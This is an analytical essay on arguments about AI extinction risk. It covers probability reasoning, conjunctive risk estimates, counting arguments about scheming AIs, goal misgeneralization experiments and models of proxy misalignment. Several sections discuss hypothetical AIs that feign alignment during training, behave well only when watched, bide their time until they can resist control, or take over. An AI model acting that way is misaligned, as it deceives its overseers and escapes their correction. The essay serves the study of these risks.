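The heuristic makes it easy to confuse three properties of an outcome: being short to describe, being reachable by many paths, and being probable. If you toss a fair coin 100 times, "all heads" is very short to describe, but it has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰. "Between 40 and 60 heads" is a little longer and has a probability of about 96%, because a vast number of sequences fit the description and a fair coin makes every sequence equally probable.

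Now suppose the coin lands heads 99% of the time. "All heads" has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, although only one sequence produces it. "Between 40 and 60 heads" will practically never happen, although it still has as many sequences as before. An endpoint's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the paths to it, so counting the paths isn't enough. A thousand paths that each have a one-in-a-million chance add up to only 0.1%.

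We have good information about these probabilities in Yudkowsky and Soares's everyday examples. Lottery organisers take care to make every draw equally likely. In the glass of hot water, the molecules constantly jumble one another, and physicists have strong evidence that this leads to the kind of arrangement that is overwhelmingly common. We have no similar evidence about how misaligned AIs would rearrange the world.

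Extinction by any means is at least as likely as extinction by a plague that an AI releases in 2031, because adding details to a prediction can't make it more likely. So people can think that Sable's story is very unlikely without thinking that extinction is. But this doesn't show that extinction is more likely than survival, because "some people survive" is also a short prediction that covers a huge number of detailed futures.

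Having many paths to an endpoint matters much more when something is pushing towards it and can change course. Someone playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. If they block one attack, it finds another. Suppose an AI had five independent ways to defeat humanity, each with a 30% chance of working, and could try them all. The probability that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. But five routes would be no better than one if a single obstacle blocked them all, and the AI might not want to try any of them.

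Barnett, who expects AIs and humans to settle instead of fighting, finds the chess comparison too vague to be useful. He asks why people should be in a zero-sum game with AI, and why all the humans should count as one player and all the AIs as the other. He also asks whether the AI wants to win at all, and whether winning means having more resources than humans or killing everyone. The six premises about indifferent AI are one attempt to answer him. If they are true, something is pushing towards a world without people and can get around obstacles, so the heuristic is reasonable. But the heuristic is not a reason for someone who doubts the premises to accept them.

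Yudkowsky thinks that even uncertainty is a reason to expect doom. In an exchange with Aryeh Englander that Bensinger quotes, he said that the more fallible all arguments about the future seem, the more one should expect the solar system to end up in what looks like a random configuration. Almost none of those configurations contain humans. He offered this as an aid to intuition, not as a complete argument. Taken on its own, it would also imply that people who are very unsure about next year should be confident that Paris will vanish, since almost none of the configurations contain Paris either. A random configuration is a good guess only if something is going to rearrange the solar system and has no preference for arrangements with people in them.

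Englander agreed that uncertainty within Yudkowsky's model needn't lower the risk. If your theory predicts that your rocket will explode, understanding rockets poorly doesn't make it more likely to land safely. But Englander asked how anyone could be so sure that the rocket was the right comparison when other people who had thought about AI had quite different models. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 99% if their own model is right and 5% if it's wrong. If they are 70% confident in the model, their overall estimate is 0.70 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.05, or about 71%. To get above 90%, they have to be more than 90% confident in the model.

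Yudkowsky replied that there would be many optimists in every possible world, however doomed, so their existence shouldn't reassure anybody. This is a fair reason not to count each optimist as separate evidence, but it doesn't do much to answer an optimist who has a good argument. It also applies in reverse, because some people would probably predict doom even in a completely safe world.

### Multiplying the steps

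Suppose an outcome needs five things to happen, each with an 80% chance given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If doom needs all five, doom has about a 33% chance and survival about 67%. If survival needs all five, the figures swap. The difference depends entirely on which outcome is treated as conjunctive, meaning that it needs every condition to hold. The other outcome is disjunctive, because a single failed condition is enough to bring it about.

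The condition "given that the earlier ones have happened" can change the result a lot. Suppose five safety measures each work 80% of the time on average. Half of all possible worlds are competent, and each measure works 98% of the time there. In the other half, each works 62% of the time. The chance that all five work is the average of 0.98⁵ and 0.62⁵, or about 50%. Treating the measures as independent would give 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The true figure is higher because success at one step is evidence that the world is competent, which makes success at the next step more likely. Failures tend to cluster for the same reason.

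Bensinger says that AI disaster is disjunctive, meaning that many different failures could each cause it, but he doesn't treat this argument as conclusive. NASA launches rockets successfully most of the time even though many things have to go right, because engineers have made each of them very reliable. When an outcome requires many things to go right, its likelihood depends on how reliable each one is. Bensinger is pessimistic mostly because he thinks humanity is nowhere near as reliable with AI as NASA is with rockets.

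The best-known attempt to multiply out the risk treats doom as the conjunctive outcome. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith breaks the danger into six premises and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

1. By 2070, people will be able to build, at an affordable price, AIs that can plan, understand the world strategically, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power (65%).
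2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of them will seek power in unintended and very damaging ways (65%).
5. This will grow until humanity is permanently disempowered (40%).
6. That will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Both figures are for permanent disempowerment, not extinction.

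A list like this can make almost anything seem unlikely, because people hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100%. Ten steps at 90% each come to only 35%. The number of steps is also partly up to the author. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which maps its claims onto Carlsmith's, includes a separate precondition that some AIs will know what they are and whether they are still in training. Adding a step shouldn't change the total if the conditional probabilities are right, but in practice it probably lowers the estimate for whichever outcome the author breaks into steps.

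Carlsmith's argument also depends less on the path than its form suggests. He thinks serious risks could arise even if AI progress is gradual, isn't self-reinforcing, and doesn't put one system far ahead of the rest. He also thinks many competing AIs could disempower humanity as thoroughly as a single one. So someone can use a conjunctive argument and still agree with Yudkowsky that many details of the path don't matter.

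Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other side and ask how humanity might survive the next few thousand years. They find four main ways:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
- Alignment: powerful AIs exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
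- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that wants to.

They treat these as four layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese, with humanity destroyed only if all four fail. The probability of destruction is therefore the product of the four chances of failure, each given that the earlier layers have failed. Their examples show that reasonable-looking guesses can produce very different results.

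| Chance that each layer succeeds | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

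In the preprint by Cappelen and colleagues, the pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. They mistakenly describe this as the ratio between the chances of survival, which are 99.99% for the optimist and 34.4% for the pessimist, a difference of only about three times. Besides extinction, "destroyed" includes a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years and a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It does not include AI rule that leaves people mostly free in their private lives.

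Cappelen and colleagues want to put the burden of proof on sceptics, who would have to explain which of the four stories they expect and why. They conclude that the risk is at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance, for example, would also have to be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work to get the risk down to 5%. But in their model humanity survives if just one story comes true. A person who gives each of the four a 50% chance, which doesn't seem especially hopeful, gets a risk of just over 6%.

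Survival needs only one of the four stories to come true, but that story may itself need thousands of successes in a row. This partly explains how survival can be disjunctive here and conjunctive for Yudkowsky. Oversight, for example, has to keep working on every dangerous AI for as long as anyone keeps building them. Cappelen and colleagues expect developers to use any gain in safety to build more powerful systems. They also argue that most safety measures depend on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and that small risks add up. If the risk were 0.1% a year and independent from one year to the next, the chance of getting through 3,000 years would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.

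Much therefore depends on whether early success lasts. The chain would stay short if aligned superintelligences could help prevent anyone from building a misaligned one, or if the yearly risk kept falling fast enough. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it would, because they expect safety and danger to grow unevenly and dangerous periods to keep recurring. Their argument is much weaker over the first few decades of powerful AI than over several millennia.

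Rory Svarc replied to Cappelen and colleagues in the same journal with *Defending Alignment*, which discusses only the alignment story. He argues that they haven't given people who think that story is likely a good reason to lower their estimate. Cappelen and colleagues expect AIs to come into conflict with people, partly because companies will train them to help some people at the expense of others. Svarc points out that nation-states also have long-term goals and favour some people over others, but that this alone is no reason to expect them to destroy humanity. He wants a concrete mechanism that leads from conflict to destruction.

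Svarc also thinks that instrumental convergence is too weak to threaten the alignment story. Like Grace, he points out that an agent can find some power useful without gaining overall from seeking more. Cappelen and colleagues would have to show that, for a wide range of goals, an AI's best option is to pursue power even if doing so destroys humanity. He thinks that this stronger claim is much less plausible and that they don't defend it.

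Yudkowsky and Soares would probably say that Svarc, in demanding a mechanism, is asking them to predict the path. But Svarc could accept a general mechanism that didn't specify dates or weapons. The three ways an indifferent AI might kill people are mechanisms of this kind, though they depend on the AI being wholly indifferent and wanting a great deal, which is much of what Svarc disputes. His comparison with nation-states has the same weakness as Grace's with corporations, because both consist of people.

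Svarc's reply matters a lot for the arithmetic. If alignment has a 90% chance of working once both plateaus have failed, the probability of destruction can't be higher than 10%, whatever the other figures are. With the pessimist's 90% for each of the other three factors, it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 7%. Svarc doesn't show that 90% is the correct figure for alignment, only that the paper's arguments don't rule it out. He also notes that negating each survival story would turn it into a doom story, and that the resulting list would look much like Carlsmith's.

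Another critic, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book in 2025, estimated the chance of disaster by multiplying the chances that each of five barriers fails. The critic gave a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents and a 70% chance that ordinary training makes them safe enough. If ordinary training fails, the critic gave a 70% chance that more sophisticated methods work. If those fail too, the critic gave a 60% chance that a frightening near miss leads people to shut the technology down and, failing that, a 20% chance that the AI can't kill or disempower everyone. The chance that all five barriers fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%. The critic still found this alarming and called themselves a rosy optimist by the standards of people who have looked into the subject.

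It is easy to be too optimistic about the later figures. If ordinary training has failed to make AI safe, the problem is probably harder than it looked, which should also lower one's confidence in more sophisticated methods. If the three middle figures were 50%, 40% and 30%, the result would be about 15%, nearly six times the critic's 2.6%, although none of the changes seems extreme. The critic's conclusion that nobody should be nearly certain of doom is better supported than that estimate.

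The figure for near misses is especially open to doubt. Carlsmith agrees that weaker AIs would probably give warnings, such as lying or trying to escape, but gives three reasons why these might not be enough. People might fix the visible behaviour and leave the cause in place, for example by training an AI not to tell lies that they can detect. More capable AIs would be better at predicting what people would notice, so warnings could become rarer even if the danger was growing. And some developers might carry on, for profit or because they thought the risk was small. He compares this with climate change, which kept getting worse after scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s.

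### Whether anyone could test the claim

A prediction about the endpoint but not the path is hard to check before it's too late. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu make this their main complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They run Mechanize, an AI company, and open by saying that their critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. They therefore have an interest in the answer, but their argument still deserves a reply.

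They ask for a theory that also makes predictions about earlier systems, so that people can check whether it works. They don't ask for an example of an unfriendly superintelligence, which would be unreasonable. They say that the book's main chapter on misalignment has almost no evidence from such predictions, and that Yudkowsky and Soares explain new findings only after the fact. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares didn't predict that AI with today's command of language would be so easy to make friendly. When people point to that friendliness, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers trained the AI to seem friendly, so it is little evidence of what the AI would do with more power.

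Barnett and colleagues think this reply could explain away anything. If a coworker brings home-made cookies to the office, they might be generous or they might be planning to poison everybody. Without specific evidence of a plot, the poisoning theory is implausible. We can dismiss it because we already know a lot about people, including how rarely they poison each other. Nobody has comparable knowledge of powerful AIs, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about what to expect of them before seeing any evidence. Friendly behaviour is still some evidence of friendly motives, but it is weaker evidence if an AI with bad motives would behave the same way.

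One reader replied to Barnett and colleagues that a logical argument can be a good reason for concern even without examples, because some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems become very capable. That's correct, and an untestable claim can still be true. But a chain of reasoning with no outside check is more likely to contain an unnoticed mistake. This is a much stronger objection to a probability above 90% than to one of 10%, and Yudkowsky and Soares claim near certainty.

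Barnett and colleagues also argue that the path affects the endpoint. Yudkowsky and Soares divide history into a time before AI can kill everyone and a time after, and argue that safety methods tested in the first period must work on the first try in the second. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is a wide range of AI power in between. Microsoft, for instance, would be hard to shut down but couldn't easily take over the world. They argue that AIs with similar power would give people the chance to find and fix problems, as developers have done with each new version of their chatbots.

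This objection is serious, but it would be stronger if the intermediate failures were sure to resemble the final one. Carlsmith warns that an AI that could resist control only in some circumstances might have good reason to behave well until it could resist in all of them. Gradual progress gives people more time to learn about AIs that misbehave before they can win, but it helps much less with AIs that wait until they can.

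Yudkowsky has defended himself by saying that endpoints can be easier to predict than intermediate points. Barnett has called this a cop-out, because forecasting usually gets harder further into the future. Defenders of Yudkowsky point out that scientists can say something useful about the climate in 2100 although they can't predict the weather in two months. Critics reply that climate scientists who make forecasts for 2100 almost always make them for 2040 and 2070 as well. Similarly, someone who knows that an asteroid will hit the Earth can normally say where to look for it beforehand, and people who think nuclear war would kill billions can explain how one bomb would kill very large numbers of people.

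Better examples support Yudkowsky's side. Chemists can often predict which stable substances a reaction will produce, even when the unstable ones that form briefly along the way are hard to observe. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute could decay at any moment, but the chance that it lasts an hour is 2⁻⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. Long before anybody knew what a working aircraft would look like, Leonardo da Vinci guessed that people would fly. He could see that birds did it, so physics didn't rule it out.

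Even so, physicists can use the half-life to predict every stage precisely if there are many atoms, because half should be gone after one minute and three-quarters after two. They can check those predictions, which is how they know they can trust the half-life for the hour. Leonardo's guess did leave out the stages, but he claimed only that something was possible and that people would probably manage it eventually. His example supports the prediction that somebody will one day build superintelligence. Barnett accepts that prediction but sees no comparable argument that the world will then settle into one particular state, let alone one in which everyone is dead.

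It is fair to ask people who are confident about the endpoint for some predictions about what happens before it, even if they can't give dates. Bensinger expects AI to pass quickly through the human range in science. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to show unintended power-seeking, and more capable ones to hide it better. Carlsmith's prediction needs careful testing, because visible misbehaviour and its disappearance could both seem to confirm the theory. Researchers would have to check whether an AI's good behaviour depends on its believing that someone is watching. If increasingly capable systems behaved equally well when they had strong reason to think they were unobserved, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

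## Arguments from counting possible goals and outcomes

Yudkowsky and Soares expect developers to train an AI towards one goal and get another. The reason in their online supplement is that "there are many ways to perform well in training". This is a counting argument, an inference that a result is likely because it holds in most of the possible cases. Applied to human survival, the argument is roughly that a trained AI could have any of a vast number of goals, and people would survive under only a few of them. Unless training strongly favours those few, the AI will probably have one of the others.

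Bensinger's argument about randomly drawn plans is similar, but he says how to weight the plans, which people who count goals often fail to do.

### A list of goals is not a probability

Suppose there are a million possible goals and ten of them leave people alive. If every goal is equally likely, people have a 0.001% chance. Now suppose training makes each of those ten goals 100,000 times as likely as each of the others. The chance becomes

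(10 × 100,000) / (10 × 100,000 + 999,990) ≈ 50%

Both cases have the same list of goals. They differ in the probability measure, the rule that assigns a probability to each goal, and the list doesn't determine that rule.

Without a measure, you could use the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities you cannot tell apart, but the result depends on how you divide up the possibilities. In an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. If every length is equally likely, the chance that the next cube has sides of 1 cm or less is 1/2. Such a cube has faces of at most 1 square centimetre, out of a possible 4, so the chance is 1/4 if every area is equally likely. If every volume is equally likely, it is 1/8. You would have to know how the factory works to choose between these answers.

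Goals are even harder to divide up. "Help people" could count as one goal or as a thousand, one for each way of helping. Some defenders of counting reply that this hardly matters, because almost any reasonable measure gives very little weight to goals that people would welcome. When somebody argued this in an online discussion in May 2026, a critic answered that it was just a counting argument about counting arguments. The critic also argued by analogy that hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution readily produces intelligent animals with legs. Counting can't show whether training would similarly favour sparing people.

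The defender agreed that the main task is to figure out what training does, and illustrated this with made-up numbers. They put the chance that a random superintelligent network would be friendly at 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹, but raised it to roughly 20% if the network had first learned from a lot of data, and to perhaps 50% after further training. If those numbers are roughly right, the tiny fraction of possible networks that are friendly has almost no effect on the final estimate.

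An argument about extinction also has to count all the goals that would leave humans alive, which are a much larger group than the goals that match human values exactly. An AI's goals could differ from the intended ones and still include enough concern for people to keep them alive. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible value for its chance of heads is wrong, but 60% is very probably within about three percentage points of the true value.

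### An argument that networks can't learn

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) is the most detailed attack on this kind of reasoning. It responds to an argument in Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* about schemers, which are AIs that pretend to share their developers' aims so that they can gain power and pursue other aims later. According to this argument, an AI that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training would help it achieve nearly all of them later. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, so training will probably produce one. If this argument worked, it would also support the premise that AI won't care whether people live, since a schemer's real goals could be almost anything.

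Belrose and Pope respond with a parody. Modern AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable settings. To generalise, or give good answers to new questions, a network has to learn something fairly specific. A network that overfits does well only on its training examples and can do anything at all on other questions. There are therefore many more ways to overfit than to generalise, so training should produce networks that overfit.

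They illustrate this with a network that Caballero and colleagues (2022) trained to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible questions (10,000²) and 19,999 possible answers. The number of ways to assign an answer to every question is 19,999 to the power of 100 million, which has about 430 million digits. After fixing the answers to the 992 training questions, the number of possible assignments still has about 430 million digits. If you picked one of these at random, the chance that it would get more than half of the new questions right would be about 1 in 10 to the power of 185 million. But networks trained on this task generalise to new questions.

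Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that networks can represent the bad assignments, by training networks to do well on one set of examples and badly on another. These networks were almost perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Their settings were often close to those of networks that generalise well. In one experiment, ordinary training produced a network that got 98.5% of new examples right, even though nearby networks got less than 53%. Belrose and Pope add that wider networks can represent more bad functions than narrow ones, but usually generalise better.

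So training doesn't pick at random from everything that fits the examples. Belrose and Pope blame the counting argument's error on the principle of indifference, which they reject altogether. They think the principle works for coins and dice only because people design those to be fair. It fails even for a die if you apply it to the angles at which the die could come to rest, because dice almost never stop on a corner.

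Some philosophers try to save the principle of indifference by applying it only to whatever is most fundamental. If an AI had a separate "goal slot" that determined the rest of its behaviour, this might justify spreading probability evenly over goals but not over behaviour. Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce such a slot, because keeping information that is useful only for goals the network doesn't have would use up its capacity. They think a goal is mostly a way for people to describe patterns in an AI's behaviour. For example, they imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a second network rates as least likely to lead to a lawsuit. They expect a longer search to find plans that the second network rates too favourably, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room and never operating, but not a plot to blackmail the hospital's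 administrator.

This is a good reason not to assume that an AI wants whatever some part of it scores highly, but it is less reassuring about an AI that makes its own long-term plans. Carlsmith, who now works on the values of Anthropic's AI Claude, replied that people buy flights to New York because they want to go to New York. An AI that reasoned about its goals as strategically as people do would have goals in a strong enough sense to make scheming possible.

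Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less, which is far too confident. They briefly mention some evidence that training works against scheming. For example, networks tend to learn functions that change little when the input changes little, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle sign that it could now escape. But refuting one argument for scheming doesn't rule out other causes. One reader who agreed that counting is weak evidence still rejected the 0.1% figure, because developers might accidentally reward scheming more than honesty.

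### Replies to the parody

Carlsmith's report contains two versions of the counting argument. The strict version is that training will probably produce a schemer because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. He didn't rely on it, because training might favour one kind of AI over the other. He gave more weight to a "hazy" version, in which there seem to be lots of ways for an AI to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason to think training avoids it. He admitted that this was "not especially principled". Belrose and Pope think the parody defeats this version too, because there also seemed to be lots of ways to overfit.

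Carlsmith answered Belrose and Pope with an analogy. Bob went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If you don't know his tastes, it seems reasonable to put a high probability on Chinese. Now suppose you learn that Bob went golfing last week, although the city has a thousand cinemas and only a hundred golf courses. Counting venues would have led you to expect the cinema, but that doesn't tell you much about where he ate. Similarly, Carlsmith argues, learning that networks don't overfit shows that training is biased towards some outcomes, but not that it is biased towards AIs that don't scheme. To show that, Belrose and Pope would have to identify some property that training selects for and schemers lack.

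He is right that good generalisation doesn't show that training disfavours bad goals. But his restaurant example makes counting look more reliable than it is. A city usually has a thousand Chinese restaurants because many people there like Chinese food, so the count is evidence of what Bob is likely to choose, whereas a list of conceivable goals isn't evidence of which ones training is likely to produce. The hazy argument is a good reason not to dismiss scheming, but we can't use it to determine whether the probability is 5% or 80%.

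Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that the parody wrongly counts functions, meaning the different ways a network could respond to every possible input. It should count the network's settings, because many settings can compute the same function. Suppose a network has 1,000 bits of memory and a general rule for addition takes up 100 of them. The other 900 can hold anything without affecting the answers, so 2⁹⁰⁰ settings add correctly. If a table of memorised answers takes up 600 bits, only 400 are left to determine what the network does with new questions, which gives 2⁴⁰⁰ settings. Although far more functions memorise than add correctly, the settings that add correctly outnumber those that memorise by a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰. Counting settings therefore predicts that networks will generalise, so the parody no longer shows that counting fails.

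Another AI researcher, who had read a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay, also thought the mistake was to count functions. In a March 2024 memo, he argued that a better version would have to estimate what share of a network's possible settings leads to scheming. Nobody understands networks well enough to do this, as Hubinger accepted. The researcher suggested that his own two papers of theorems about power-seeking also relied on irrelevant counting arguments. He concluded that the usual counting arguments provide almost no evidence for scheming, and that people who had relied on them should greatly lower their estimates of how likely it is.

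That is good advice for anyone who based their estimate mainly on counting. But he was writing about AIs trained on a large body of text and then lightly trained with human feedback. He explicitly excluded AIs trained to be autonomous agents, and he was worried about people giving such agents large projects. Companies have since done a lot of agent training, so his conclusion doesn't cover many of the systems that now matter most.

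### Which goals are simple for a network

If training favours simple functions, it matters which goals are simple. Steven Byrnes, who also took part in the debate over Belrose and Pope's essay, thinks counting and simplicity are two ways of looking at the same thing. "The goal is helpfulness" takes longer to write than "the goal is" followed by whatever random bits are in memory. The second is simpler because it doesn't specify the goal, but nearly any goal those bits could encode would be bad for people. And if an AI understands its training well enough to scheme, almost any of these goals would give it a reason to produce the right answers.

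But the network has to represent more than its goal. Suppose a random goal takes 50 fewer bits to describe than helpfulness, and the machinery for scheming takes an extra 60. If each extra bit halves the weight, the honest AI gets 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as much weight as the schemer. If the machinery takes only 40 bits, the ratio is reversed. Nobody has measured either quantity in a large network, and it isn't clear that description length is the right measure of simplicity for networks.

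Byrnes accepts that deception takes more computation than honesty, because a deceiver must track both the truth and its false story. But he points out that anyone asking about very powerful AI has already assumed that it can plan and deceive, so it would already have much of the machinery that deception needs. Carlsmith thinks the extra computation that scheming requires probably matters more than the bits saved by a simpler goal.

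Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument. By the same reasoning, they say, training should prefer a network that overfits and gives the same answer to every new question, because that behavior is very simple. Carlsmith replies that fitting the training examples and then switching to a completely different rule doesn't seem simple. He argues that a schemer follows one rule throughout, which is to pursue its real goal, even though it seems to make the same kind of switch when it stops behaving well. Whether that rule is simple for a real network is an empirical question.

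### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues ran a small experiment on this kind of question in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They trained an AI to collect a coin in CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, they saw that the AI had learned to go right rather than to collect the coin.

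Both goals fitted the original training perfectly, and so did an astronomical number of stranger rules. Counting the rules would lead us to expect one of the strange ones, but the AI learned something simple and closely related to what the researchers wanted. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just a couple of percent of training levels, the AI learned to go for the coin, even though countless strange rules still fitted those levels.

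Training can therefore produce the wrong goal even in a simple game, although a little extra data can sometimes correct it. The correction worked because the researchers could create levels in which the two goals led to different behaviour. But developers can't give an AI a real opportunity to take over the world and see whether it spares people. They could simulate one, but a capable AI might recognise the simulation. The CoinRun AI couldn't have recognised a test, and Byrnes considers scheming far beyond such systems, so the experiment doesn't show how an AI that understands its own training would respond to correction.

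Language models provide evidence from more capable systems. Chatbots trained to follow instructions using examples in English also follow instructions in other languages. A critic of counting raised this example against someone who thought that bad ways to generalise vastly outnumber good ones, even after weighting them by how readily networks learn them. The critic asked why the same reasoning wouldn't rule out image recognition and speech synthesis, which work well. These successes are fairly strong evidence that training often favours what developers want in cases they can check. They are much weaker evidence about how an AI would behave in a situation as unusual as having the power to kill everyone.

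Belrose and Pope argue that training, like evolution, only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. One reader objected that human fertility has fallen to about 0.78 children per woman in South Korea and 1.0 in China. Evolution shaped human desires in a very different environment, and those desires no longer lead people to have as many surviving children as they could. As the environment changes, developers can correct an AI much faster than evolution can correct humans, but only while they still control the AI.

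### Is killing half of humanity a narrow target?

Similar reasoning appears in arguments about how many people would die. In a 2026 reply to Redwood Research's notes, which estimate that a takeover would kill about half of people in expectation, Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, argued that either relatively few people would die or practically everyone would. He gave these probabilities:

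- 29% for extinction, or for an AI keeping a tiny fraction of humans alive in zoo-like conditions
- 8% for a superintelligence killing more than 1% but less than 99% of people
- 63% for it killing less than 1%

He added that about 89% of people would die in expectation if there was a takeover. This follows if takeovers make up exactly the first two groups. If everyone dies in the first group and half of people die on average in the second, the expected share is (0.29 + 0.04) / (0.29 + 0.08), or about 89%. But this excludes takeovers that kill almost nobody. If 10 of the remaining 63 percentage points were such bloodless takeovers, the figure would be roughly 0.33 / 0.47, or 70%. With 20 points, it would be about 58%, not far above Redwood's estimate. Much of the apparent disagreement could therefore come from how likely Levin thinks a bloodless takeover is.

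Levin compares a conflict with superintelligence to an airliner accident. He says most accidents kill nobody, and about half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board. Only a small minority kill around 35% or 50% of the passengers. Planes can crash at many speeds and angles, but very few combinations produce forces that kill about half of the people inside. He thinks the AI case is loosely similar, in that only a small fraction of the possible combinations of an AI's abilities and intentions would lead it to kill about half of humanity.

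Airliner crashes tend to kill everyone or no one because all those on board are in the same crash and can survive roughly similar forces, while the forces vary enormously between crashes. Suppose crashes were spread evenly over ten equal steps of severity, with everyone surviving the first few steps and everyone dying in the last few. If the most force each passenger could survive fell within the same step for all of them, only a tenth of crashes would kill some passengers and spare others, compared with six-tenths if those limits were spread over six steps.

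Humanity is more like the second case, because people live on different continents and some have much better access to food, medicine and shelter than others. A disaster can easily kill a large share of them and leave the rest. The Black Death, for example, killed between a third and a half of Europe's population by most estimates. A superintelligence could be far more thorough than a plague, but we can't tell from the airliners whether it would be. "A small slice" of abilities and intentions also means little without a measure over them, and the argument about goals has the same gap.

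Some of Levin's other reasons do include mechanisms. He thinks people would fight back if an AI's industry threatened to boil the oceans. Either they would win early, or the AI would exterminate them to remove the threat. For billions to die and the rest to survive, he argues, the AI would have to care enough about people to avoid wiping them out, but too little to avoid killing billions as a side effect. This range may be wider than he suggests. An AI might kill billions to win a war and then spare the survivors because they were no longer dangerous and keeping them alive took few resources.

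He also argues that defences often hold until they suddenly collapse. Hospitals keep pandemic deaths low until they run out of capacity, and an army can protect civilians from genocide until it loses. This explains why deaths might jump, but not why everyone would die. If a collapse raised deaths tenfold from 2% of the population, 80% of people would still be alive.

He also argues that abilities can quickly exceed the level needed to kill everyone. Within a few decades of Hiroshima, humans went from being able to destroy one city with a bomb to being able to do so tens of thousands of times. He expects a superintelligence to gain a similar excess of destructive power. But the example also shows that being able to destroy something isn't the same as having a reason to, since no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

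Levin doubts that a rogue AI would carefully calculate what it would give up by keeping people alive. He says that current AIs often defy humans because they have slipped into a hallucinatory, psychotic or deliberately malicious persona, and he expects some future failures to be similar. An AI in that state might try to kill everyone even at great risk to itself. This weakens any forecast that relies on the AI sparing people because it would give up little by doing so. But an AI that acts irrationally is also more likely to fail and leave many people alive.

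## What mathematical models of misaligned optimisation show

People who make counting arguments often don't specify what they are counting or how much weight each case should get. Anyone who builds a mathematical model has to specify both. Some models in this debate describe an AI whose goal leaves out something people value. Others estimate what an AI would probably do when nobody knows its goal.

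### A goal that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of quantities that a person cares about. The person always wants more of each, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The person can't change the world directly, so they give a robot a stand-in goal, or proxy, that includes only some of the quantities. The robot then keeps changing the world until it has achieved as much of the proxy goal as the limited resources allow.

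The simplest case has two goods. Someone divides one unit of resources between them, with *a* going to the first and *b* to the second, so *a* + *b* = 1. Their true utility is ln *a* + ln *b*, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra bit of a good is therefore worth less than the one before, and running out of either is infinitely bad. The best division is half and half. Now suppose the robot's proxy is ln *a* alone.

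| Amount left for *b* | Proxy (ln *a*) | True utility (ln *a* + ln *b*) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −1.39 |
| 0.1 | −0.11 | −2.41 |
| 0.01 | −0.01 | −4.62 |
| 0.000001 | −0.000001 | −13.82 |

The proxy can't rise above 0, and the robot brings it closer to 0 by pushing *b* towards 0. Between the last two rows, the proxy rises by about 0.01 while the person's true utility falls by more than 9. True utility falls without bound as *b* approaches 0.

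Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this. If the robot's changes settle into a final state, every quantity missing from the proxy will be at its minimum there, however much people value it. Otherwise, the robot could get a higher score by reducing that quantity and using the freed resources for something in the proxy.

The harm from this can be limited. If true utility in the two-good case were √*a* + √*b*, the robot would still drive *b* to zero, but utility would fall only from about 1.41 to 1. A second theorem gives two conditions under which the robot will eventually push the person's utility below any level, however terrible. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted quantity must be able to fall low enough.

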